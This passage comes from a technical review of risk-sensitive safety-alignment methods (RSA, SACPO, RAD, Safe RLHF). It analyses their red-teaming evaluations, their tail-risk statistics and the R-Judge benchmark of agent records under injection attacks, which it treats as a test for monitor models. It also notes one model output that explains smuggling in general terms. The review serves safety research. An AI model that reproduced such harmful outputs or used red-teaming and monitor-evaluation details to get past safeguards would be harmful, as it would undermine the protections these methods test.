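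The theory behind RSA connects drift to harm because, in an ideal solution, each token's log-ratio tracks its risk-aware cost, so the tail of one is also a tail of the other. A model trained on about 27,000 pairs of answers may not come close to that solution.

One version of RSA uses CVaR for Φ, and the other uses the entropic risk measure, (1/μ) · log(mean of exp(μX)), where X is the log-ratio and a larger μ means more risk aversion. Suppose training cuts one token's probability from 10% to 1% and raises the others in proportion. The log-ratios are 2.30 for that token and −0.10 for the rest. Their mean, an ordinary KL divergence, is 0.14. If high log-ratios count as bad, the entropic measure with μ = 1 gives 0.60 and CVaR at 0.9 gives 2.30. Unlike CVaR, the entropic measure uses every token, but it gives large log-ratios exponentially more weight.

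A further variant, also borrowed from SACPO, mixes two models. The developer trains a safety model with a deliberately large λ, then averages its weights with those of the helpfulness-trained model. Changing the shares gives a new balance without any further training. (The formula printed for RSA gives the share q to the helpfulness-trained model, but the results make sense only if q is the safety-trained model's share, as in SACPO.)

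### The evaluation

Zhang and colleagues trained RSA and SACPO from the same Alpaca-7B model, on the same PKU-SafeRLHF data and with nearly identical settings. For Safe RLHF, they downloaded the three Beaver checkpoints, so comparing RSA with SACPO is much fairer than comparing it with Safe RLHF.

Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA) measured helpfulness on 129 benign prompts from AlpacaEval, a public set of instructions, and harmlessness on 83 red-teaming prompts from the Safe RLHF project. The SACPO team had introduced this split after noticing that, when the same red-teaming prompts were used for both measures, GPT-4 rated safe models as more helpful than the team thought they were. RSA used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as its judge.

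The split seems to affect the results. Beaver-v3's helpfulness lead over Alpaca-7B was 245 Elo points when GPT-4 judged it in 2023, but only 47 here, where Beaver-v2 scored 101 points below Alpaca-7B. The change of judge may explain part of the difference.

The main charts plot each model's win rates against Alpaca-7B, with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other. Another chart gives Elo scores, with Alpaca-7B at 1,000. The table shows the Elo scores for the versions without mixing. Lower settings put more weight on safety.

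| Setting of the safety step | RSA, helpfulness | SACPO, helpfulness | RSA, harmlessness | SACPO, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1154 | 1070 | 1123 | 1115 |
| 0.05 | 1247 | 1141 | 1315 | 1301 |
| 0.025 | 1182 | 1243 | 1331 | 1394 |
| 0.01 | 1182 | 1267 | 1404 | 1389 |

An evaluator who tested only the 0.05 setting would conclude that RSA is both more helpful and safer, while one who tested only 0.025 would conclude the opposite. Neither setting is right for a comparison, because the same number can produce different amounts of safety training under different losses.

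A curve over settings avoids this choice. For any required level of harmlessness, an evaluator can find each method's most helpful model. At a required harmlessness of 1,300, SACPO's best model has a helpfulness of 1,267 and RSA's has 1,247. At 1,380, SACPO's best is still 1,267, but RSA's falls to 1,182. Only RSA reaches 1,400. Without mixing, SACPO therefore has the better curve over almost the whole range, despite the overall claim that RSA outperforms SACPO.

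RSA does much better with mixing. The lengths in this table are averages on the benign prompts, for which the charts give no unit.

| Share of the safety-trained model | RSA, helpfulness | SACPO, helpfulness | RSA, harmlessness | SACPO, harmlessness | RSA, length | SACPO, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1251 | 1194 | 1148 | 1059 | 477 | 690 |
| 0.5 | 1303 | 1170 | 1266 | 1132 | 496 | 919 |
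| 0.75 | 1323 | 1120 | 1317 | 1193 | 552 | 1083 |
| 0.90 | 1321 | 1177 | 1437 | 1430 | 581 | 505 |
| 0.95 | 1318 | 1190 | 1391 | 1471 | 594 | 525 |
| 0.99 | 1306 | 1128 | 1443 | 1179 | 601 | 1169 |

RSA with a share of 0.90 scores higher than nine of the ten SACPO models on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The exception is SACPO with a share of 0.95, which is less helpful but has the highest harmlessness score of any model in the evaluation, even though SACPO has no risk aversion.

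RSA's lead is also smaller than it looks in the table. SACPO's strongest model on both measures is the unmixed one at 0.01, which trails RSA's 0.90 model by 54 points on helpfulness and 48 on harmlessness. Those gaps mean RSA would win about 58% and 57% of comparisons. In a direct comparison on 129 and 83 prompts, the standard errors would be about 4 and 5 percentage points, so neither lead would be clear. Some of the helpfulness lead also came before the safety step, since Ra-DPO trained for helpfulness alone scored 43 points above ordinary DPO.

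SACPO's mixed models look like a faulty baseline. Moving the share from 0.95 to 0.99 barely changes the averaged weights, yet the average length of responses to red-teaming prompts grows from 408 to 1,512 and harmlessness falls by 292 points. The results at these two shares may come from different training runs or generation settings. In the printed examples, mixed SACPO models repeat phrases such as "I believe in you" until the text cuts off. The original SACPO experiments found that mixing worked well at shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so a problem in the replication could account for much of RSA's advantage at those shares.

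### Response length

Language-model judges often prefer longer answers, so a method that makes a model write more can raise its helpfulness score even if the advice is no better. The correlation between average length and helpfulness Elo is about 0.82 across 20 models. This excludes the six mixed SACPO models, whose runaway text distorts their lengths.

Longer answers may contain more useful information, so this correlation doesn't prove that DeepSeek-R1 was biased. But the comparison changes when the answers are equally long. RSA with a share of 0.25 and unmixed SACPO at 0.025 both have an average answer length of 477 on the benign prompts, and their helpfulness scores are 1,251 and 1,243, respectively. SACPO's model scores 246 points higher on harmlessness.

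One matched pair cannot settle the question. With the individual judgements, an evaluator could fit a model such as:

> probability that A beats B = σ(a + b · (length of A's answer − length of B's answer))

The value of a then estimates A's advantage for answers of equal length. This adjustment can overcorrect because it also removes any real benefit of a fuller answer, so an evaluator should report the win rate with and without it.

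### The claim of reduced tail risk

Zhang and colleagues claim that RSA suppresses rare but severe harms. Their most direct evidence is a set of box plots showing harmlessness scores from 0 to 10 in eight categories, including crime, privacy and physical harm. They report that RSA's scores are less spread out than those of Alpaca-7B, Beaver-v3 and SACPO.

A box plot's box covers the middle half of the scores, while a claim about rare harm concerns the extreme end. The 83 prompts also leave only about ten for each category. Even a perfect result would show little about rare failures. If a model violates safety on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no violation on n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

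> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 3.5% for n = 83 and 26% for the ten prompts in a category. A single violation among the 83 would raise the overall bound to 5.6%. An evaluator would need 2,995 prompts without a violation to lower the bound to one in 1,000. Sampling each of the 83 prompts many times would reveal more about those prompts, but not about how often the model fails on others.

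Comparing two methods is harder still. If one model fails on 2% of prompts and another on 1%, the first has a 19% chance of a perfect score on 83 prompts and the second has a 43% chance. It would not be surprising if the two tied, or even if the worse model scored higher.

Zhang and colleagues also plot the models' outputs in two dimensions and show that RSA separates answers to harmful prompts from answers to benign ones more cleanly. This could happen just because refusals resemble each other, so it doesn't show that the answers to harmful prompts are safe. In one printed example, the mixed RSA model warns against smuggling, then addresses a user who is "determined" to go ahead and explains in general terms that smuggling involves hiding goods from customs officials. The unmixed SACPO model only advises against it.

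The comparison also does not isolate the effect of risk aversion. RSA adds a token-by-token drift term to SACPO, with its own weight, and makes that term risk-averse. A version of RSA that replaced Φ with an ordinary mean would keep the drift term and remove only the risk aversion. Without a test of that version, even a clear lead over SACPO could come from tighter control of drift rather than risk aversion.

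### R-Judge

For a second test, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used R-Judge, which measures whether a model can recognise unsafe actions by AI agents, although they describe it as a measure of whether a model stays safe over long conversations. For *R-Judge*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) collected 569 records of agents using tools such as email and banking software. The model under test reads a record, writes an analysis and labels the agent's actions safe or unsafe. A model can recognise a dangerous action without being any less likely to take one. *StepGuard* (2026) accordingly treats R-Judge as a test for guard models, which monitor what other models do.

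Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe, and specificity is the share of safe records that it labels safe. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct. The results cover the 414 records involving injection attacks, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that an agent reads.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
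|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 64.00% | 39.72% | 56.02% |
| SACPO | 83.00% | 22.90% | 62.52% |
| RSA, entropic version | 91.00% | 30.84% | 68.68% |
| RSA, CVaR version | 81.00% | 49.07% | 68.79% |
| Before training, tested by Yuan and colleagues | 66.50% | 66.36% | 65.68% |
| Labelling every record unsafe | 100% | 0% | 65.15% |

The percentages imply 200 unsafe records and 214 safe ones. The entropic version caught 182 unsafe records but also flagged 148 safe ones. The CVaR version caught 162 and flagged 109 safe ones. Their F1 scores are almost equal and only about 3.5 points above the score of a monitor that flags every record.

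The untrained model's specificity differs by almost 27 points between the two papers, and in the original test it was higher than that of either RSA version. The wording of the prompt may explain the difference, because this model's specificity across the whole benchmark fell from 68.40% to 56.88% when Yuan and colleagues added a list of risk types to the prompt. RSA's improvement over SACPO may still be real, since both went through the same test, but it is an improvement in classifying transcripts, in a set-up where the untrained model did unusually badly.

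## Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (2026): comparing whole distributions of harm

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, acts on the costs of whole responses, whereas RSA acts on token-by-token drift, which is only indirectly related to harm. RAD keeps Safe RLHF's reward model, cost model and adjustable multiplier, but replaces the limit on mean cost with a comparison between the full distribution of the trained model's costs and that of the reference model's.

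Stochastic dominance is awkward as a training goal because, as *Beyond Expectations*, a paper on learning with stochastic dominance, points out, it gives only a partial order, so there is no single "most dominant" model to aim for. RAD avoids this problem by comparing the trained model with a fixed reference model. But an unchanged copy of the reference would pass a simple dominance test, since its costs are no higher than the reference's at any quantile. RAD therefore requires a certain amount of improvement.

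### Adding up the improvements

RAD lines up each model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them quantile by quantile. With Q for the trained model's quantile function and Q₀ for the reference model's, it computes:

> total improvement = ∫ max(Q₀(q) − Q(q), 0) dq, with q running from 0 to 1

Training then maximises the drift-penalised reward, subject to a total improvement of at least κ. In the experiments, κ was 10.

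Suppose each model gives ten responses:

| | Lowest five | Next four | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's costs | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| Trained model's costs | −15 | −15 | +40 |
| Improvement | 5 | 25 | −30 |

The total improvement is (5 · 5 + 4 · 25)/10 = 12.5, so the trained model meets a limit of 10. Its worst response has four times the cost of the reference model's worst, but the formula replaces the difference of −30 with zero. The model would still pass if its worst response had a cost of 400. RAD's constraint therefore requires improvement in total but allows the model to get worse at some quantiles, which dominance would not allow.

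Adding up the worsened quantiles in the same way gives a total worsening of 3, and the two totals are related:

> total improvement − total worsening = mean cost of the reference model − mean cost of the trained model

Here 12.5 − 3 = 9.5, which matches the fall in the mean from 0 to −9.5. The total improvement is never smaller than the fall in the mean, so any model whose mean is 10 below the reference model's passes RAD's test. Some models whose mean has fallen by less, including this one, also pass. In that respect, the unweighted constraint is looser than the expected-cost limit it is meant to replace.

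A constraint that enforced dominance would limit the total worsening to zero or a small tolerance. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this by penalising every quantile at which dominance fails. One of its penalties is max(m − x, 0)², where x is the lead at a quantile and m is a margin. With m = 1, the nine improved responses in the table would add nothing, and the worst one would add 31² = 961. The method applies the penalty to the probabilities that a model assigns to good and bad answers in a preference dataset. Its experiments tested general quality, so they provide little evidence about harm. A different paper also called *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify an improvement at any chosen quantile, which also stops a gain at one quantile from offsetting a loss at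 another.

Even true dominance would not prevent responses to some prompts from becoming less safe, because RAD pools the responses to different prompts. Suppose the reference model's costs are −10 on one prompt and +10 on another, and training changes them to +5 and −15. Sorted from lowest to highest, the costs go from −10 and +10 to −15 and +5, so each is 5 lower. The trained model dominates, although it now gives an unsafe answer to a prompt that the reference model answered safely.

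### Weights and the "dominance difference"

RAD can also multiply the improvement at each quantile by a weight w(q), using the weights of any spectral risk measure. With the weights for CVaR at 0.9, only the worst tenth of the costs counts. The model in the table fails that version because its one response in the worst tenth got worse.

The same gap remains inside the tail, though. If half of the worst tenth improves by 30 points and the other half worsens by 30, the weighted improvement is 15, so the model passes a limit of 10 even though its CVaR is unchanged.

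With M for the risk measure that has weights w, the earlier relation becomes:

> weighted improvement − weighted worsening = M(reference model's costs) − M(trained model's costs)

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues prove this and use it to connect RAD with spectral risk measures. If the weighted worsening is zero, a weighted improvement of κ guarantees that the risk measure has fallen by at least κ. They add that the worsening typically approaches zero near the end of training, but the constraint doesn't ensure this, and their results do not report the worsening separately.

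*Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance* lists the left side of the relation as the "dominance difference". As the right side shows, this is the difference between two risk scores, or between two means when the weights are equal. The model in the table has a dominance difference of +9.5 over the reference model but does not dominate it. A positive value can't demonstrate dominance, because the subtraction combines the total worsening, which dominance requires to be zero, with a quantity that dominance doesn't restrict. To support a claim of dominance, a researcher would have to publish the total worsening separately or plot both quantile functions.

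### Training through optimal transport

Optimal transport is the problem of pairing the items in two collections so that the total gap between paired items is as small as possible. RAD pairs the trained model's costs with the reference model's, and defines the gap for each pair as max(reference cost − trained cost, 0). If the trained costs are −15 and +12 and the reference costs are −10 and +10, pairing them in order from lowest to highest gives a total gap of 5, while pairing them the other way gives 25. With this definition of the gap, pairing in order always gives the smallest total, so the smallest average gap per pair equals the total improvement.

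Melnyk and colleagues use this fact to train by sorting. RAD adds a randomness term that blurs the matching slightly, so the result varies smoothly as any one cost changes. Sinkhorn iteration, a standard procedure, solves the blurred problem.

To turn a change in quantiles into a change in the probabilities of particular responses, RAD gives each response a bonus, which is multiplied by λ and added to the response's drift-penalised reward. Without the blurring, the bonus is the total weight of the quantiles where the response's cost is no higher than the trained model's cost and the trained model is already better than the reference model.

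If the trained model is better everywhere, the equal-weight bonus falls steadily from 1 for the safest response to 0 for the worst, with a median response getting 0.5. With CVaR weights, every response in the safest 90% gets the full bonus of 1, and the bonus then falls to 0 across the worst 10%. The CVaR version therefore gives no extra bonus for making an already safe response safer. RePO is similar, but its boundary is fixed at a cost of zero, whereas RAD's moves with the model's distribution.

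The bonus depends on a response's rank, not on how far its cost lies above the others. The worst response in a batch gets the same bonus whether its cost is 20 or 100. An exact formula would divide each quantile's contribution by the density of costs at that point, but the density is unknown, so RAD leaves it out, following earlier work on quantile constraints. This weakens the training signal most in the extreme tail, where the density is low.

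Under the second condition, if the trained model is worse than the reference model throughout the worst 5%, every response in that 5% gets a bonus of zero. Training still moves probability away from these responses, but it doesn't distinguish bad ones from disastrous ones.

### The experiment and its matched limits

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B and first trained it on the Alpaca instructions. They trained one reward model and one cost model on the *BeaverTails* comparisons and used both for every method. Safe RLHF and all RAD versions also had the same drift penalty (β = 0.1). They tested on the *BeaverTails* test prompts and reported results over three seeds.

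This avoids the main problems of using a downloaded Beaver checkpoint as the baseline. However, Safe RLHF ran with the settings from the 2023 paper, which Dai and colleagues had chosen for Alpaca-7B. Nobody knows how much Safe RLHF would have gained from tuning for Qwen.

The position of zero on the cost scale is also uncertain. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues describe a cost model trained on comparisons alone, but also say they followed Safe RLHF's procedure, which adds safety labels. This uncertainty matters more for reading "97% safe" as a claim about human judgement than for ranking two models.

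They tested seven weightings. Besides equal weights, VaR and CVaR at 0.9, and the linear weights w(q) = 2q, there were three more:

- Power weights, w(q) = 3q².
- Exponential weights, w(q) = 3e³ᑫ/(e³ − 1), which are about 20 times as large for the worst response as for the safest.
- Wang weights, which come from insurance pricing and rise gently.

In training, the VaR version replaces the single quantile at 0.9 with a bell curve of weights centered there, with a bandwidth of 0.1. If that bandwidth is a standard deviation, about 40% of the weight falls on the worst tenth of outcomes, which true VaR ignores.

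To make the methods comparable, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues set κ to 10 and Safe RLHF's limit on mean cost to −10. The reference model's mean cost was close to zero, so both settings correspond to an improvement of 10 points. With equal weights, the two settings match exactly if no quantile gets worse.

For the other weights, 10 points on one risk measure are not equivalent to 10 points on another. The reference model in the table has five costs of −10 and five of +10, so its mean is 0 and its CVaR at 0.9 is 10. A model whose ten costs are all 0 meets the CVaR version's limit exactly but misses Safe RLHF's limit by 10 points. A model with nine costs of −15 and one of +35 has a mean of −10, which meets Safe RLHF's limit exactly, but its CVaR of 35 is far above the CVaR version's limit of 0. Neither limit is stricter than the other, and they push training towards different models.

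Another problem with the Wang version is that its printed weights add up to about 2.85 instead of 1. If training used them in that form, a weighted improvement of 10 would require only about 3.5 points on the ordinary scale. The reported results fit this, since the Wang version's weighted advantage over the reference model is about three times its unweighted one.

As with RePO, a better match would compare finished models that have the same average cost.

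### Safe-response rates and tail costs

A response counted as safe if the shared cost model gave it a cost of zero or below. The reference model's safe-response rate was 0.55 and Safe RLHF's was 0.93, with a standard deviation that rounds to 0.00. In the table, a positive advantage means a lower cost or risk than Safe RLHF's. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three seeds.

| RAD version | Share of weight on the worst 10% | Safe-response rate | Advantage in average cost | Advantage in the version's own weighted risk |
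|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10% | 0.92 ± 0.05 | +7.92 ± 11.23 | +7.92 ± 11.23 |
| Wang | 14% | 0.96 ± 0.00 | +5.74 ± 5.00 | +27.91 ± 14.99 |
| Linear | 19% | 0.94 ± 0.03 | −7.33 ± 7.63 | −0.49 ± 11.59 |
| Power | 27% | 0.96 ± 0.01 | −3.50 ± 6.34 | +9.45 ± 8.67 |
| Exponential | 27% | 0.96 ± 0.01 | +8.18 ± 11.04 | +22.16 ± 10.04 |
| VaR | about 40% | 0.88 ± 0.10 | −66.06 ± 46.66 | −2.95 ± 10.93 |
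| CVaR | 100% | 0.97 ± 0.00 | −12.54 ± 2.80 | +56.61 ± 10.39 |

Five of the seven RAD versions give more safe responses than the baselines, although the paper states that RAD models do so consistently. The equal-weight version is about level with Safe RLHF. The VaR version is 5 points lower on average, with a spread so wide that its three runs must have differed greatly.

With three seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side of the average. By that standard, the only clear advantage in the last column is CVaR's in its own weighted risk. The exponential version comes close, but its interval extends about 25 points to each side and includes zero. The intervals also favor RAD because they aren't adjusted for testing seven versions.

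Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues calculated the advantages with unnormalised weights, which multiply all the values for one weighting by the same constant, so the advantages are not in points of cost. Their signs are meaningful, and values can be compared within a weighting, but +56.61 for CVaR and +27.91 for Wang are on different scales. On average cost, the advantage over the reference model was +138.51 for Safe RLHF and +126.84 for the CVaR version, so the CVaR version achieved about 92% of Safe RLHF's reduction.

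The CVaR result is the most informative of the seven. This version has a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but a lower cost in the worst tenth and less than half the violation rate (3% against 7%). The other nine-tenths of its costs must therefore be higher on average than Safe RLHF's, so neither dominates the other. Risk-averse training should have this effect, because it reduces the costs of the worst responses in exchange for some margin on responses that are already safe.

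It also rules out a uniform shift in costs, which the RePO experiments left open as an explanation. Such a shift can't raise the average cost and also reduce violations, so the shape of the distribution must have changed.

The change seems to have lowered reward in some versions. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues also used the reward model to compare the models' responses. Against Safe RLHF, the CVaR, VaR and linear versions lost more comparisons than they won, while the other four versions were about level. Safe RLHF trained at a stricter limit might also have reached a safe-response rate of 0.97 by giving up some reward. One run at a limit of −10 isn't enough to tell, so the CVaR version may just be at a different point on the same trade-off between reward and safety.

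The very small spreads should also be checked. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, describes a bug in how a common training library shuffles data across processors. The bug made runs with different seeds come out identical, and after Li fixed it, standard deviations reached 2 percentage points. Safe RLHF's average cost varied slightly between the three seeds here, so something differed between them, but anyone replicating the study should confirm that each seed produced a separately trained model and not just new sampled responses.

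### Splitting safety by which response won on reward

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues also report each model's safe-response rate separately for prompts where its response had a higher reward than the rival's and prompts where it had a lower one. Two of the comparisons with the reference model show that this split can easily mislead readers who use it to check whether a model is safe only because it is unhelpful.

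| RAD version | Safe when its reward was higher | Safe when its reward was lower | Safe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Exponential | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

The VaR version looks much safer in the middle column, although its overall violation rate is three times that of the exponential version. The column compares the two models on different prompts. The exponential version seldom scored below the reference model on reward, and its 0.66 covers only the small and unusual group of prompts where it did.

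The groups also depend on which model the equal-weight version is compared with. Its safe-response rate was 0.65 on prompts where its reward was lower than the reference model's, and 0.83 on prompts where its reward was lower than Safe RLHF's. Its overall rate was 0.92 in both comparisons, so the difference came only from how the prompts were sorted.

A model can have higher safe-response rates both on prompts where it beats a rival's reward and on prompts where it doesn't, without being safer overall. Suppose model X beats the rival's reward on 90 of 100 prompts, and responds safely to 86 of those and 6 of the other 10. Model Y beats the rival's reward on 50, and responds safely to 49 of those and 43 of the other 50. Y's rates are 98% and 86%, against 96% and 60% for X, yet both models gave 92 safe responses in total.

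Training affects both reward and cost, so sorting prompts by reward after training selects different prompts for each model. Sorting them by something fixed in advance, such as the topic or whether the request is harmful, avoids this problem. Measuring the share of all prompts on which a model's response is both safe and higher in reward than the other model's also avoids it.

### HarmBench

HarmBench is a public set of harmful requests for red-teaming. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues used it to test the models on prompts unlike those in training, and neither the scorers nor the choice of checkpoints depended on it. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini compared two models' responses and chose the less harmful one or declared a tie. This also provides a check on the results above, which were scored by the same cost model that guided training.

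Every trained model clearly beat the reference model. Safe RLHF won 68.1% of its comparisons and lost 11.5%, and the RAD versions won between 67.1% and 76.6%. The comparisons with Safe RLHF were much closer. The lead in the last column is the win rate minus the loss rate.

| RAD version | Wins against Safe RLHF | Ties | Losses | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 30.4% ± 2.0 | 48.9% ± 1.1 | 20.7% ± 2.7 | +9.7 ± 4.6 |
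| Exponential | 28.0% ± 6.1 | 52.2% ± 7.0 | 19.9% ± 2.2 | +8.1 ± 5.9 |
| VaR | 39.6% ± 10.6 | 28.6% ± 16.8 | 31.8% ± 9.7 | +7.8 ± 11.4 |
| Linear | 34.2% ± 2.8 | 37.0% ± 12.8 | 28.9% ± 13.4 | +5.3 ± 14.5 |
| CVaR | 28.6% ± 7.8 | 46.5% ± 2.1 | 24.9% ± 6.6 | +3.7 ± 14.3 |
| Wang | 24.7% ± 1.7 | 49.7% ± 7.4 | 25.5% ± 8.1 | −0.8 ± 9.1 |
| Equal weights | 38.0% ± 6.9 | 22.2% ± 15.0 | 39.8% ± 8.4 | −1.8 ± 3.4 |

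The paper gives no standard deviation for the lead, but it follows from the other three, because wins, ties and losses always add up to 100%:

> SD of the lead = √(2 · (SD of wins)² + 2 · (SD of losses)² − (SD of ties)²)

For the power version, this gives a standard deviation of √(8 + 14.6 − 1.2), or about 4.6 points. An interval of 2.5 standard deviations extends 11.6 points to each side, so even the best-supported lead, 9.7 points, could be zero. None of the seven versions is clearly better or worse than Safe RLHF.

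Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues conclude that giving more weight to the tail makes a model more robust on unfamiliar prompts. The averages partly support this, since the five versions with the most weight on the worst tenth all have positive leads. But the lead doesn't grow with the weight, and the CVaR version, which puts all its weight on that tenth, has the smallest lead of the five. The VaR version had the lowest safe-response rate on the BeaverTails prompts but won the most comparisons with the reference model on HarmBench. Three noisy runs are too few to tell whether that reversal comes from the prompts, the judge or chance.

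Pairwise preferences also don't measure a model's violation rate. If two models comply with every harmful request and one gives slightly vaguer instructions, that model can win every comparison without giving a safe response. A tie can mean two refusals or two equally dangerous answers. About half of the comparisons between Safe RLHF and the power, exponential and Wang versions were ties, and the violation rates depend heavily on which kind of tie these were. Scoring each response separately as safe or unsafe would have measured those rates directly.

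### The optimiser

RAD and Safe RLHF use different optimisers as well as different constraints. Safe RLHF uses a version of PPO that *BeaverTails* calls PPO-Lagrangian, while RAD uses REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO). If one optimiser works better than the other, the constraint paired with it will look better than it is.

PPO works token by token. A second network, the critic, estimates how well a partly written response will turn out, and PPO limits how far each update can change a token's probability. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) gives the loss for the Safe RLHF version, which computes this limited update separately for reward and cost, then combines the two using λ.

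RLOO treats the whole response as one action and has no critic. It samples k responses to a prompt and compares each one with the others:

> advantage of a response = its score − average score of the other k − 1 responses

RAD used k = 2. If the two responses score 7 and 4, their advantages are +3 and −3, so the update makes the first more likely and the second less likely. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that subtracting the other scores reduces noise without the extra memory a critic needs. Without a critic, RAD needed two graphics processors, while Safe RLHF needed four.

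To test how much the optimiser can matter, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, trained models with PPO and RLOO on the same reward model and measured how often GPT-4 preferred their outputs to reference answers. With two samples per prompt, RLOO's win rate was 74.2% on a summarisation task, against 67.6% for PPO. On dialogue prompts, RLOO's win rate was 47.6% against PPO's 29.2% with a Pythia model, and 62.2% against 32.0% with a Llama model.

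These win rates measure general preference, not violations, and the largest gap may overstate the usual difference. The Llama model trained with PPO wrote only 16.5 tokens on average, compared with 58.6 for RLOO, which suggests the PPO run had gone wrong. The variance of the rewards also differed, at 2.3 for PPO and 3.0 for RLOO, so an optimiser can change the spread of a model's scores as well as their average. This matters because RAD's argument is about the spread.

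Later results on mathematics problems are similar. *Agent-R1* (2025) used the same prompts and sampling set-up for every optimiser, and RLOO was among the most accurate late in training, while PPO was more volatile. The optimiser might also help explain why HC-RLHF scored higher than Safe RLHF on helpfulness.

The equal-weight version of RAD is a partial control for this problem. It uses RLOO like the other versions, and its constraint is the closest to a limit on the mean. If RLOO alone made models safer, this version should have beaten Safe RLHF. Its safe-response rate was 0.92 ± 0.05, against 0.93 for Safe RLHF, and it trailed by 1.8 points on HarmBench, so there is no sign that RLOO alone improved safety.

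The equal-weight version is only a partial control, because it differs from Safe RLHF in more than the optimiser. Its constraint is looser wherever some quantile gets worse, and its bonus depends on the rank of a cost instead of its size. Either change could have cancelled a benefit from RLOO. The comparison that matters most for RAD's argument is between the CVaR and equal-weight versions, which share an optimiser and differ only in their weights. Their safe-response rates are 0.97 and 0.92, but the equal-weight results vary so much between seeds, with an interval of about 12 points on each side, that the comparison is inconclusive. The difference between CVaR and Safe RLHF is clear, but those two methods also use different optimisers.

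The study shows that the complete RAD recipe with CVaR weights gave this 3-billion-parameter model fewer violations and lower tail costs than one Safe RLHF setting, according to the cost model that guided both. The ranking could change at another model size. In Li's experiments, SimPO, a variant of DPO, ranked last of five methods on school mathematics at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion.

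One more set of runs would largely separate the effect of the constraint from that of the optimiser. These runs would use RLOO to train models with Safe RLHF's ordinary limit on mean cost, which requires only replacing RAD's bonus with the cost multiplied by −λ. If those models also reached a safe-response rate of 0.97, the optimiser would be the more likely source of the gain. If they stayed near 0.93, the gain would be attributed to the tail weights.

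## Estimating rare harmful outputs (2025–2026)

In the RAD experiment, failures happened several times in every 100 responses. Risk-averse methods are also meant to prevent failures that happen once in thousands of responses. Most of the evaluations in the previous sections were too small to measure rates that low, which requires either far more responses or a different way of sampling them.

### What one response per prompt can miss

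Suppose two models both have a violation rate of 5%. Model D fails half of the time on 10% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Model E fails 5% of the time on every prompt. With one response to each of 1,000 prompts, both models produce about 50 violations, so the results don't distinguish them. With ten responses per prompt, about 10% of D's prompts and 40% of E's produce at least one violation.

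The difference matters for methods that target the tail of each prompt's response distribution. Sampling one response per prompt can't show which prompts are risky, because a prompt that produces a harmful response once in 10,000 samples will almost always look safe.

Even a second response per prompt helps, as the mixed pairs in the Safe RLHF data showed. With 1,000 prompts, about 50 of D's pairs would be mixed, compared with 95 of E's.

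### New prompts or repeated responses

Let p(x) be the probability that a response to prompt x is a violation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from the randomness of the responses. For n prompts with k responses each, this gives:

> variance of the estimated violation rate = (1/n) · [variance of p(x) across prompts + (mean of p(x) · (1 − p(x)))/k]

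Repeating prompts reduces only the second part. The two parts are 0.0225 and 0.025 for model D, and 0 and 0.0475 for model E.

| Sampling plan | Standard error, model D | Standard error, model E |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 response each | 0.69 points | 0.69 points |
| 1,000 prompts, 10 responses each | 0.50 points | 0.22 points |
| 10,000 prompts, 1 response each | 0.22 points | 0.22 points |

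Sampling ten times as many responses to the same prompts reduces D's standard error by only about a quarter, and no number of repeats could bring it below 0.47 points. In this calculation, new prompts always reduce the error at least as much as repeats do, and usually much more, because some prompts are riskier than others for real models.

Repeats still make sense when prompts are scarce or expensive. If writing and checking a new prompt costs c times as much as generating and scoring a response, the most efficient k is:

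> k = √(c · (mean of p(x) · (1 − p(x)))/(variance of p(x) across prompts))

For model D with c = 9, the best plan is about three responses per prompt.

Responses to the same prompt are not independent, so D's 10,000 responses to 1,000 prompts give about as much information about its violation rate as 1,900 responses to different prompts. Groups of related questions in a test cause the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for these groups can make standard errors over three times as large.

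*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, gives an example of a report that mixes the two units, prompts and responses. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five responses to each, and reported four cases in which the model's response was more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts. If a case means a prompt with at least one such response, the number of harmful responses could be from 4 to 20 out of 1,640, or 0.2% to 1.2%. The report doesn't give the rate per response, which is more useful because users receive responses.

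### How many responses a rare failure needs

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 responses, an evaluator needs 29,956 independent responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The earlier bound for a test with no violations uses the same calculation.

Measuring how often a model fails takes many more draws than seeing it fail once. If the violation rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 draws is expected to contain three violations, and the standard error of the estimated rate is 58% of the rate itself. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the rate takes about a million draws.

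Comparing two models is even harder. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 4,670 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. By the same formula, detecting a drop from 0.01% to 0.005% takes about 470,000 prompts per model. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce these numbers, but an evaluator still can't tell from a few thousand ordinary responses which model has fewer one-in-10,000 failures.

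### Repeated sampling on StrongREJECT

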